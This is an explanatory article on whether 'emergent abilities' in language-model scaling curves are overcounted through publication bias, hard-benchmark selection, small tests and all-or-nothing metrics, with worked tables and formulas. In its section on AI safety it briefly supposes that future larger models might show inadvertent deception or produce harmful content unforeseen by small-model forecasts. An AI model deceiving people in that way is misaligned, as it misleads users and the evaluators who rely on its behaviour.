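# Selection bias in research on emergent abilities of language models

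## Emergent abilities, and why the share of tasks that show them matters

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Developers usually build such models in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or by training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes). Larger models generally perform better, and on many tasks the improvement is gradual enough to forecast. Researchers have also reported emergent abilities, which small models lack altogether and larger models turn out to have.

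Selection bias arises because nobody sees results from every task people could test a model on, or even from every task they have tested one on. If striking results reach readers more often than dull ones, sudden gains will look more common than they are.

### What counts as a jump

The commonly used definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of earlier results. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. The survey identifies these abilities from scaling curves, which plot performance on a task against model size or training compute. For an emergent ability, performance stays near the level of random guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above that level. The curve shows a jump if this rise happens within a narrow range of scale.

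The verbal definition of emergence is looser than the picture of a curve that jumps. Suppose accuracy on a task rises from zero by a few points with each larger model. The smallest model cannot do the task and the largest can, so the ability meets the verbal definition, but the curve has no jump. In practice, researchers mostly call an ability emergent when the curve jumps.

One of the earliest examples is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a model family from OpenAI with eight sizes between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the family, tested each model on 2,000 random problems, such as "What is 556 plus 497?", each preceded by 50 solved ones. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the right number. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent on this task and two others from the same paper: TriviaQA, a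 set of general-knowledge questions, and a puzzle in which the model must restore a word spelled backwards.

| Parameters | Three-digit addition | TriviaQA | Reversed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15 | 6.96 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 0.45 | 16.3 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 0.30 | 26.5 | 0.00 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55 | 32.1 | 0.17 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75 | 42.3 | 0.24 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90 | 51.6 | 0.30 |
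| 13 billion | 8.40 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
| 175 billion | 80.4 | 71.2 | 0.44 |

A program that always answered 999, the most likely sum, would be right about once in a thousand problems. The model with 6.7 billion parameters got 18 of the 2,000 problems right, which is hardly better. The next larger model got 168 right, and the largest got 1,608.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, use this curve to illustrate what they call abrupt specific capability scaling. They contrast it with the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text in general, which falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. They argue that the two can coexist because any single task is a tiny part of what a model does. They compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

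The addition curve is coarser than it looks on a graph, because GPT-3 has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The results therefore don't show how steeply accuracy rises within that thirteenfold gap. Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges at 13 billion parameters, where the model still gets more than 90% of problems wrong, while Ganguli and colleagues place the transition between 6 and 175 billion. Researchers also dispute how much of the steepness comes from giving no credit for nearly right answers.

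### Do jumps exist, and how common are they?

One sound example is enough to show that jumps exist, however many other tasks improve smoothly. Addition is a decent candidate, at least for accuracy on exact answers. Luck can't explain 1,608 correct sums out of 2,000. The GPT-3 team searched the training data for the test problems and found only 17 of the 2,000, so memorization explains very little of the score. Many of the wrong answers came from mistakes like failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. Wei and colleagues also show a similar curve for LaMDA, a Google model family, on a related arithmetic test, with the threshold at 68 billion parameters.

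Examples of jumps, however good, cannot show how common jumps are. That requires a base rate, which is the share of all tasks in a defined set that show a jump. The definition has to specify the models as well as the tasks, because the result can depend on which models are included. On the Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell apart the senses of a word, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when it saw a single solved example, but Google's PaLM beat chance at 540 billion parameters. The task would therefore count as a failure in a study that stopped at GPT-3 and as a jump in one that included PaLM. The model size needed to beat chance on a given task can also vary between model families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beats chance on some tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion does not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

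Most accounts of emergent abilities give examples without reporting what share of tasks show them. Ganguli and colleagues give three examples. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), an explainer for general readers, also charts three abilities that appear abruptly, and mentions that many tasks either improve predictably or surge, without giving the proportions. Wei and colleagues show eight jumps in their main figure, though they also sort the tasks of the whole BIG-bench suite in an appendix. It is reasonable to illustrate a phenomenon with clear examples, but readers learn almost nothing from them about how many tasks lack such jumps.

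Selection bias mainly distorts estimates of how often emergent abilities occur. It can also distort the evidence that they exist at all, if someone searches enough small, noisy tests and keeps the one whose curve happens to bend at the right place. An example used to show that they exist therefore needs a large test and preferably a second model family that repeats the pattern.

Arguments about AI safety depend both on whether emergent abilities exist and on how common they are. Ganguli and colleagues warn that studies of small models may miss harmful abilities that appear only in large ones. Wei and colleagues write that future models might show behaviours such as inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content. One real jump in ability is enough to make the warning reasonable. Deciding how much to rely on forecasts from small models requires knowing how often jumps occur, because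 an evaluator who expects a surprise on one ability in a hundred can rely on those forecasts far more than one who expects a surprise on one in two. The concern is still current. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, has sections on phase transitions and emergence and on forecasting how models will behave. However, even a good base rate for trivia and word puzzles might be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, which are a different set of tasks.

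### Four kinds of null result

In research on emergent abilities, a null result is any tested task on which performance does not jump. Wei and colleagues' classification of BIG-bench tasks includes four broad kinds of null result, and each makes a less striking paper than a jump does, for a different reason.

Smooth tasks improve gradually with scale, as TriviaQA does in the table, and a reader who knows about scaling laws expects this. Borji (2017) observes in *Negative Results in Computer Vision* that reviewers may find a successful replication boring or predictable, and they may react the same way to a smooth scaling curve. GPT-3's TriviaQA score did attract notice, but because it beat the best earlier systems, not because of the shape of its curve.

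A flat task is one on which no model tested does better than chance. The reversed words task is nearly flat, since the largest GPT-3 model restored fewer than one word in two hundred. Such a result is hard to interpret because the models may lack the ability, the prompt may have been confusing, or the scoring may have been broken. For reversed words, the GPT-3 team pointed out that the model receives text in chunks of about 0.7 words on average, so it has no direct access to the letters it must reverse. Borji notes that researchers who fail to reproduce a finding may be accused of not following the right procedure, and an author who reports a flat curve faces much the same accusation. Flat results can also go out of date. Wei and colleagues list flat tasks as candidates for future emergence, since the next model may succeed.

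Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale, including several BIG-bench tests of social bias and one of movie recommendation. The selection bias argument fits these tasks least well, because a decline is surprising, and a contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, was devoted to such declines. Still, a developer has little reason to lead the announcement of a new model with something it does worse than the old one, and a sceptical reviewer can attribute a modest decline to a quirk of the test.

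The remaining tasks are too noisy to classify. A few in BIG-bench don't have enough questions, and on others performance has no clear relation to scale. Borji distinguishes a negative result from "no result", meaning an experiment whose design or data cannot support a conclusion either way. Much of this group falls into the second category, which leaves little to write a paper about.

These arguments are all based on incentives. Borji was writing about replication in computer vision. His remarks make it plausible that null results on language-model tasks are published less often than jumps in performance, but they don't show how large the difference is.

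### The file drawer and its neighbours

The concern that published studies may be a biased sample of the studies people carry out is much older than language models. Theodore Sterling was among those who raised it in 1959. Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by accident, while the 95% that found nothing sit in file drawers. The textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?* credits Rosenthal with the term "file drawer problem". It also quotes the psychologist Anthony Greenwald, who in 1975 described the publication system in parts of behavioural science as "a device for systematically generating and propagating anecdotal information". Later evidence supported the general concern, though not the extreme case. Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam (1995),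 in *Publication Decisions Revisited*, examined research from 11 major journals and concluded that published results do not represent the results of all studies.

Rosenthal's file drawer problem concerns unpublished studies of the same hypothesis, whereas the unpublished results on emergent abilities concern different tasks. If 19 hidden studies found nothing and one published study found an effect, the hidden ones are reason to doubt that the effect is real, and Rosenthal proposed a way to calculate how many it would take to overturn a conclusion. A hidden smooth curve for TriviaQA is no reason to doubt the curve for addition, but counting it lowers the proportion of tasks on which performance jumps.

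Four terms in this area are easy to run together:

- Publication bias is the tendency for a result's chance of being published to depend on what it shows.
- The file drawer is where the losing results end up, as whole studies that nobody outside the laboratory sees.
- Selective reporting happens inside a paper that does appear, when its authors show some of the tasks, metrics or runs they examined and leave out the rest.
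- Task selection comes earlier still. Someone decides which tasks to put in a benchmark before there is any result to hide, and a benchmark builder who discards every question that current models already answer has changed the mix of curves without suppressing anything.

A task on which performance improves smoothly with scale can go missing from published research in any of these ways, and the remedies differ. For example, asking journals to accept null results does not help with a task that no one included in the benchmark.

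A milder form of selection, which none of the terms quite covers, happens when later writers choose which published results to cite. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* has an appendix with the scores for every task, setting and model investigated, including the very poor scores on reversed words. Later writers who wanted an example of abrupt improvement reasonably chose the arithmetic results. The null results remain in print, but a reader who knows only the later accounts won't see them.

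### How selection changes the share

A short calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let p be the true share of tested tasks that show a jump. Let a be the probability that a jump gets published, and b the same probability for a null result. Out of all tested tasks, a fraction pa are published jumps and a fraction (1 − p)b are published null results. The share of jumps among published results is therefore

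published share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

As an illustration, not an estimate, let p = 0.10, a = 0.8 and b = 0.1. Of 1,000 tested tasks, 100 show a jump and 900 do not. Researchers submit 80 of the jumps and 90 of the null results to journals and preprint servers. Jumps then make up about 47% of the 170 submitted results, although only 10% of the tested tasks show one and no one has misreported anything.

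When a equals b, selection has no effect and the published share is p. When b is zero, every published result is a jump, however rare jumps are, as long as there is at least one to publish. Rosenthal's extreme case works the same way, with false alarms in place of jumps.

The relation is simpler in odds, that is, the number of jumps for each null result. Dividing published jumps by published null results gives

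published odds = pa / ((1 − p)b) = true odds × (a/b)

and turning this round,

true odds = published odds × (b/a)

In the example, the published odds are 80 to 90, or 0.89, and b/a is 0.125. Their product is 0.11, or odds of 1 to 9, which is the 10% share that the calculation began with. If publication were ten times rarer for everything, with a = 0.08 and b = 0.01, the published share would still be 47%, because only the ratio b/a matters.

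Anyone who knew b/a could correct the literature in one line. The published papers do not contain it. They supply 80 jumps and 90 null results, and those two numbers are compatible with any true share above zero and below one, depending on what the reader assumes about the drawer:

| Chance that a null result is published, relative to a jump (b/a) | True share of jumps if the published share is 47% |
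|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 1/2 | 31% |
| 1/8 | 10% |
| 1/50 | 2% |

As the first row shows, b need not be smaller than a. If it became fashionable to debunk emergent abilities, smooth curves might be easier to publish than jumps, and the literature would then understate the share of jumps. Collecting more papers does not show which row is right, because a larger sample from the same process only makes the 47% more precise. Rosenthal wrote in his abstract that one cannot tell how many studies people have conducted but never reported. Finding b/a requires outside information, such as a list of everything a group tested, including results it did not publish.

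The formula corrects only for selection between test and publication. Because p is still the share among tasks that somebody chose to test, the formula doesn't correct for a skewed choice of tasks. It also treats each task as a separate submission, but papers usually report several tasks together. The reversed-words result was published because it was one row in a paper about GPT-3, and no editor had to find it interesting. For tasks in a paper that reports every score, b/a is 1, though the ratio could still be far below 1 for the few curves that other writers choose to reproduce.

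## How tasks are chosen for benchmarks

In the formula above, p is the share of jumps among tasks that somebody chose to test. Most of those tasks come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. People who build benchmarks have good reason to prefer questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't be used to rank models or measure later progress.

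Keeping only tasks that models fail produces a floor effect, in which a test is so hard that scores bunch together at the bottom and hide real differences in ability. On a scaling curve, these low scores form the flat stretch before a jump. The choice of tasks therefore builds in the flat stretch, but whether a fast rise follows depends on how larger models perform.

### Three rules for picking hard tasks

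BIG-bench is a suite of more than 200 tasks from many contributors. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) quotes its stated aim, which was to probe language models and extrapolate their future capabilities. The organizers therefore asked for tasks that they believed to be beyond the language models of the day. The suite still included some tasks on which models were already making progress. Ye and colleagues mention two tasks, including answering questions about facts from Wikidata, on which the BIG-bench team itself identified almost linear improvement with scale.

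*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) used a stricter procedure to choose questions that test whether models repeat common human misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They then tested each question several times on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned about the model's errors, they wrote another 380 questions without testing them on it, and combined the two groups into a benchmark of 817.

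The filter therefore partly explains GPT-3's low score. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 and three other model families on a multiple-choice version of the test, and no model did significantly better than guessing. Larger models mostly did worse than smaller ones. A year later, Wei and colleagues included TruthfulQA among the eight jumps in their survey's main figure. They note that its builders had curated it adversarially against GPT-3. The jump occurred in DeepMind's Gopher family, whose smaller models stayed at chance while the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20% above chance.

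It is hard to say how much of that jump comes from the filter. Lin and colleagues never filtered questions against Gopher, so the filter can have lowered Gopher's scores only to the extent that Gopher makes the same mistakes as GPT-3. It probably makes many of them, since both families learned from large amounts of human text. But shared mistakes would explain why the smaller Gopher models score low, not why scores rise at 280 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues also intended the benchmark for models that see no solved examples first, and suspected that examples would make a model look more truthful than it is. Wei and colleagues present the Gopher curve as a result with solved examples.

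Lin and colleagues also expected larger models to absorb human misconceptions more thoroughly and so to do worse, which gave them a reason for the difficulty unrelated to making later progress look impressive. As a check, they wrote questions with the same syntax that did not touch on misconceptions, and the larger models did better on these. The format was evidently not the cause of the larger models' poor results on the original questions.

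The third rule produced BIG-bench Hard, a subset of 23 BIG-bench tasks. Suzgun and colleagues kept tasks on which no model in earlier evaluations had beaten the average human rater. This rule doesn't guarantee that earlier models scored near chance. A two-choice task on which the best model scored 60%, well above guessing, would still qualify if people averaged 70%.

Ye and colleagues tested how well subsets such as BIG-bench Hard represent the rest of BIG-bench. They searched for small groups of tasks from which a statistical model could best predict a new model family's scores on the remaining tasks. BIG-bench Hard was a poor choice for its size, because they found a group one third as large that was equally informative. They found a similar problem with BIG-bench Lite, another popular subset, so the difficulty of the tasks may not be the reason. Their test also measured only how well a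 subset predicts scores, and a subset could do that well while containing far more sudden jumps in performance than BIG-bench as a whole.

Wei and colleagues took four of the eight jumps in performance in their main figure from BIG-bench and a fifth from TruthfulQA. The builders of both benchmarks looked for things that models could not do.

### The same curve in five places

An invented example shows how difficulty alone can change the look of a curve. Suppose there are five tasks with exact answers, so that guessing earns nothing. Accuracy on each task follows the same formula,

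accuracy = C / (C + h)

where C is a model's training compute and h is the compute at which a model gets half the answers right. On the usual logarithmic scale for compute, this gives an S-shaped curve that takes an 81-fold increase in compute to climb from 10% to 90%. The tasks differ only in h, which slides the curve to the left or right without changing its shape.

A developer has trained seven models, each with roughly three times the compute of the one before. Later it trains two much larger models, which differ tenfold in compute because training at this scale is expensive. (The GPT-3 family has a similar gap between its two largest models.) The table gives accuracy in per cent.

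| Compute | Task A (h = 30) | Task B (h = 300) | Task C (h = 3,000) | Task D (h = 30,000) | Task E (h = 300,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 50 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 77 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 91 | 50 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 97 | 77 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| 10,000 (new) | 100 | 97 | 77 | 25 | 3 |
| 100,000 (new) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 77 | 25 |

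A benchmark builder keeps only the tasks on which the best existing model scores below 5%, which leaves D and E. The two new models later score 25% and 77% on task D, where the seven earlier models scored 3% or less. If the developer had skipped the model that scored 25%, accuracy would have gone from 3% to 77% in one step.

Task A also rose from 3% to 77%, over an equally wide hundredfold range of compute. Its rise would not seem abrupt, because three models fall between those two points and there is no long run of failures before them. The difference between A and D is where the developer's models fall on the compute scale. Task D's rise occurs at the largest scales anyone has trained, where there are few models.

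The share of tasks that count as jumps also depends on which tasks are chosen, even when each task's curve stays the same. In this example, a curve counts as a jump if at least four models score below 5% and accuracy then passes 50% within a hundredfold increase in compute. With all nine models, C and D count as jumps, so the share is two in five across all the tasks and one in two among those the builder kept. Adding a tenth model with ten times more compute brings E to 77% and makes it a jump too, so the shares become three in five and two in two.

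The scores in this example are calculated rather than measured, and the example assumes that every task's curve has the same shape. If some curves are steeper than others, part of the abruptness in the kept tasks would be real. Only testing models at intermediate compute levels could show whether it is. In the example, a model with a compute of 3,000 would score 9% on task D and one with 30,000 would score 50%, and the curve would begin to look like task A's.

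### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4

Two recent benchmarks went from very low scores to nearly perfect ones in about a year or less. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The benchmark's makers describe every version of it as "easy for humans, hard for AI" in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the previous year's contest.

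According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a game qualifies for the benchmark only if at least two of the ten members of the public who try it finish all of it on first sight. A program that presses buttons at random should also not solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. The Foundation released previews so that early tests on AI systems could guide the design, but it describes no rule that removed a game because a model had solved it. The selection is therefore looser than TruthfulQA's, though the benchmark is explicitly meant to be hard for AI.

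The scoring method makes low scores even lower. For each level, the Foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needs by the number the system takes, then squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human gets 1% for the level instead of 10%. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that finishes only the first can get at most one fifteenth of the full score, however well it plays that level.

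FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems, the hardest of which take a specialist several days. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It keeps two of the remaining 43 public and scores models on the other 41.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Conditions |
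|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Best official score at release, no harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Old set, 48 private problems |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Old set, 48 private problems |
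| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Revised set, developer's own figure |

A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model sees at each turn, what it can remember and which tools it has. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores under two harnesses for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. Astra's scores under the two harnesses differ by 37 percentage points.

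Even within the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. More reasoning did not always raise the score, since Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning, twice its score at the "low" setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used figures from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

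OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. When OpenAI's researchers let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history, the model finished all six levels. A plot of scores by date would show a large gain, even though the model's size and training had not changed.

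The near-zero scores at launch are ambiguous in the same way. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that a Duke University team had built around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The Foundation reads this as evidence that handcrafted harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, which seems right. The difference on the first game also means that some of the zero scores failed to measure an ability that a different set-up could bring out.

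For FrontierMath, the main change was to the problem set. The early result in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the later one in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* both come from the old version, in which 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. A faulty problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong, which can lower every score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records one such case from January 2026, when a repair to the grading program gave five model configurations credit for a problem they had already solved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 98% on the revised set, which would be 40 of the 41 private problems. The repairs may therefore explain part of the difference between 38% and 98%, though it would be surprising if they explained most of it.

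Neither benchmark provides a scaling curve, because the table compares products from different companies and different months. These products differ in size, training methods, and how long they reason before answering. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 took about half a year, but it doesn't show whether performance rises within a narrow range of compute.

Results on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, show how plotting scores by date can mislead. According to the Foundation's account in *ARC-AGI-3*, models without a reasoning stage still do poorly on it however large they are, and the big gains came when developers taught models to reason at length before answering. A plot by date makes it look as if the ability emerged as models grew, when on this account it came from a new method.

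### What a floor leaves open

Benchmark builders have a reason to prefer tasks D and E to task A in the invented example. The three largest models score 97%, 100% and 100% on task A, so it can't show which of them is best, whereas tasks D and E will be informative for years. ARC Prize makes the same argument for its own series, saying that benchmarks must advance as models do.

One replacement benchmark, presented in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Requiring that nobody has solved a problem is about as strict as selection for difficulty can get, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. If later models do well, the scores will again show a floor followed by a rise, and the floor will again be a result of how the problems were selected.

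A low starting score does not determine how fast scores will later rise, however, or whether they will rise at all. Wei and colleagues count dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, which was built to resist the methods of its time, rose slowly. The winning entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of its private test, and the best score four years later was 53.5%. The difficulty of the games does not fully explain the fast rise on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize offers a tentative explanation. It had expected AI systems to solve games clumsily at first, with many wasted actions. Instead, performance was closer to all or nothing, and a leading model that grasped how a game worked generally went on to play it about as efficiently as a person. If that is right, the rise was steep partly because of the kind of task being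 tested.

Some jumps also appear on benchmarks whose questions cannot have been chosen to defeat GPT-3. Performance on the Word in Context benchmark, which dates from 2019, before GPT-3 existed, jumped only with the largest PaLM model. Wei and colleagues may have picked this benchmark out of many because of its curve, but that selection would have come after the questions were chosen.

Choosing hard tasks is justified for ranking models, and hard tasks don't automatically produce jumps. But the share of these tasks that show jumps can't be taken as the rate for tasks in general, because the benchmark's builder has left out tasks on which performance rose earlier, among smaller and more closely spaced models. The size of the error depends on how steeply performance rises with compute and on where along the compute scale the rise occurs for each task. Neither can be determined from a hard benchmark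 when it is released.

Even the direction of the error depends on when jumps are counted. With only the seven original models, tasks D and E are both flat. After two more models are added, one of the tasks shows a jump, and after a third, both do. Someone using these tasks will conclude that jumps are rare on hard tasks if they count early, and that jumps are the rule if they count a few years later.

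## How many metrics, small tests and single runs produce apparent jumps

A benchmark has fixed questions, but its users choose which models to test and which metric, or rule for turning answers into a score, to apply. Most sets of answers can be scored with several metrics. Every combination of task, metric and model family has its own scaling curve, and with each extra curve, a jump that looks worth reporting is more likely to appear by chance.

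Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo warn in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that it may affect claims of emergent abilities. For BIG-bench alone, they count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families. They put the total at about a million combinations, but those figures multiply to 88,000. Even that is probably too high, because they also report that BIG-bench has only 39 preferred metrics in all, and some, such as a gender bias score, suit only a few tasks. With two metrics per task, the total would be 4,400.

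The warning still applies with the smaller number. Suppose, hypothetically, that a curve with no real jump had a one in a thousand chance of appearing to have one. Then 4,400 such curves would give 4.4 false jumps on average, and 88,000 would give 88. These averages hold even when curves are related, as they are when two metrics score the same answers, although the false jumps then tend to cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues raise multiple comparisons as a possible problem but don't claim to have measured its size.

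### Lucky scores on small tests

How often luck produces a jump depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose a test has 32 questions with four options each, and a model guesses every answer. It will get eight right on average. The chance that it gets at least 14 right, a score of 44%, is

P(X ≥ 14) = Σ C(32, k) × (1/4)^k × (3/4)^(32 − k), summed from k = 14 to 32, ≈ 0.016

That is about one chance in 63. Someone who gives the model 200 different tests of this kind should expect about three scores this high, and has a 96% chance of seeing at least one.

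A high score from the largest model counts as a jump only if the smaller models stay near chance. Suppose all eight models in a family are guessing, and a jump means that the largest gets at least 14 answers right while each of the others gets at most 11. The probability of a jump on one test is then about 0.009. Across 200 tests, one family would produce 1.8 false jumps on average, and ten such families would produce about 18.

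False jumps matter most when real ones are rare. If 10 of 1,000 tasks had a real jump in one model family, about nine others would show a jump by chance. A preference for publishing jumps would favour both kinds equally, so nearly half of the published examples would be false.

Large tests escape this problem because a guesser's score varies less as questions are added. For n questions with four options, the standard deviation of the score is

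√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

which is 7.7 percentage points for 32 questions and 1.0 for 2,000. A score of 44% is therefore 2.4 standard deviations above chance on the short test and 19 on the long one, and no realistic amount of searching would turn up a guesser that far out. A second set of questions helps too. The chance that the same guesser gets 14 out of 32 twice running is about one in 4,000.

### Scores that give no credit for nearly right answers

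Metrics can also produce a jump without any luck. Language models write their answers in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word or a few digits. Under exact match, an answer counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

exact match = p^L

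The table applies this to answers of five tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.24% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

As accuracy per token rises from 50% to 90%, exact match rises from 3% to 59%. A plot of exact match shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, while the average number of wrong tokens in the same answers falls in a straight line.

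Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model with 30% accuracy per token gets about one answer in 400 completely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero nearly four times out of five. Its real progress over the model with 10% accuracy per token would usually not show in the scores. Using too few questions can therefore hide the beginnings of an ability in a small model on exact-answer tests, and can make a large model appear to have an ability it lacks on multiple-choice tests.

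Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas by having four sizes of GPT-3 multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models grew. The improvement became smooth when the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. This is good evidence that the metric and the size of the test shaped a well-known jump. However, the curve is coarse because it has only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest.

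The three-digit addition scores in the first section allow a rough check on how much the metric explains. If each answer has three digits (about half the sums have four) and mistakes on different digits are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the published score. It rises slowly from 11% for the smallest model to 21% at 6.7 billion parameters, then reaches 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. On these assumptions, exact match exaggerated the jump but did not create all of it. Mistakes in addition are not independent, however, because a forgotten carry affects particular digits. The smoother curves that Schaeffer and colleagues measured directly therefore deserve more weight, though they come from different problems.

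Multiple-choice scoring has no long answers to multiply out, but it does have a threshold. BIG-bench's Multiple Choice Grade gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and otherwise nothing. Suppose a model gives the right option 24% and its favourite wrong option 26%. If a slightly larger model swaps those two figures, its score on the question goes from 0 to 1. A monograph on deep learning theory by Zhilin Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts the general case as

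reported accuracy = P(Z > τ)

where Z is an underlying score that varies from question to question and τ is the threshold for success. Z can drift upwards slowly while reported accuracy rises fast, provided that many questions sit just below the threshold and cross it together.

Averaging can also produce an apparent jump. Zhao notes that a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions may look stagnant while accuracy on both is changing. For example, if half the questions are easy and accuracy on them falls from 40% to 20%, while accuracy on the hard half rises from 10% to 30%, the average stays at 25%. When accuracy on the easy half recovers, the average will seem to rise suddenly.

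Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities, through the choice of metric alone. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a cutoff, the curve jumped for some cutoffs. In another experiment, networks learned to name handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but a jump appeared when an answer counted as correct only if every character in a sequence was right. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not how many published jumps arose that way.

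### An emergence score for BIG-bench

For a wider survey, Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula from the BIG-bench team that measures how abrupt a curve is. With the models in order of size, and y₁, y₂ and so on as their scores, it is

emergence score = s × (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²)

The sign s is +1 if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest score does, and −1 if it comes from a smaller one. The numerator is the total range of scores, and the denominator is the size of a typical step between successive models. A large value means that one or two steps account for most of the range.

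Eight models that improve by equal steps get an emergence score of exactly 7. The GPT-3 results in the first section score 6.9 for TriviaQA, 7.3 for reversed words and 321 for three-digit addition. Using the estimated accuracy per digit lowers the addition score to 25, which is still well above 7.

A search that uses this formula can mistake a large gap in model size for a sudden gain, because the formula uses the order of the models but not the differences in their size. The formula also breaks down when most of the score changes from one model to the next are zero, because the denominator is then zero. This happens when the first seven models in a family score zero on a short exact-answer test and the eighth gets one question right. Schaeffer and colleagues treat a high value only as suggesting emergence.

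"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. It also reports that the jumps labelled by hand by Jason Wei, who led the 2022 survey "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", fell under only four metrics. Multiple Choice Grade and exact match accounted for more than 92% of them.

These counts fit the idea that metrics cause jumps, but they are weaker evidence than they look. A metric that applies to one task has few opportunities to show a jump, so it is no surprise that most of the 39 show none. The 92% should be compared with the share of all BIG-bench curves that use the two metrics. If that share were nine tenths, about nine tenths of the jumps would appear under those metrics even if the choice of metric made no difference.

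A better test holds the task and the models fixed and changes only the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose outputs on BIG-bench are public. They took the tasks on which its scores jumped under Multiple Choice Grade. The jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the correct answer.

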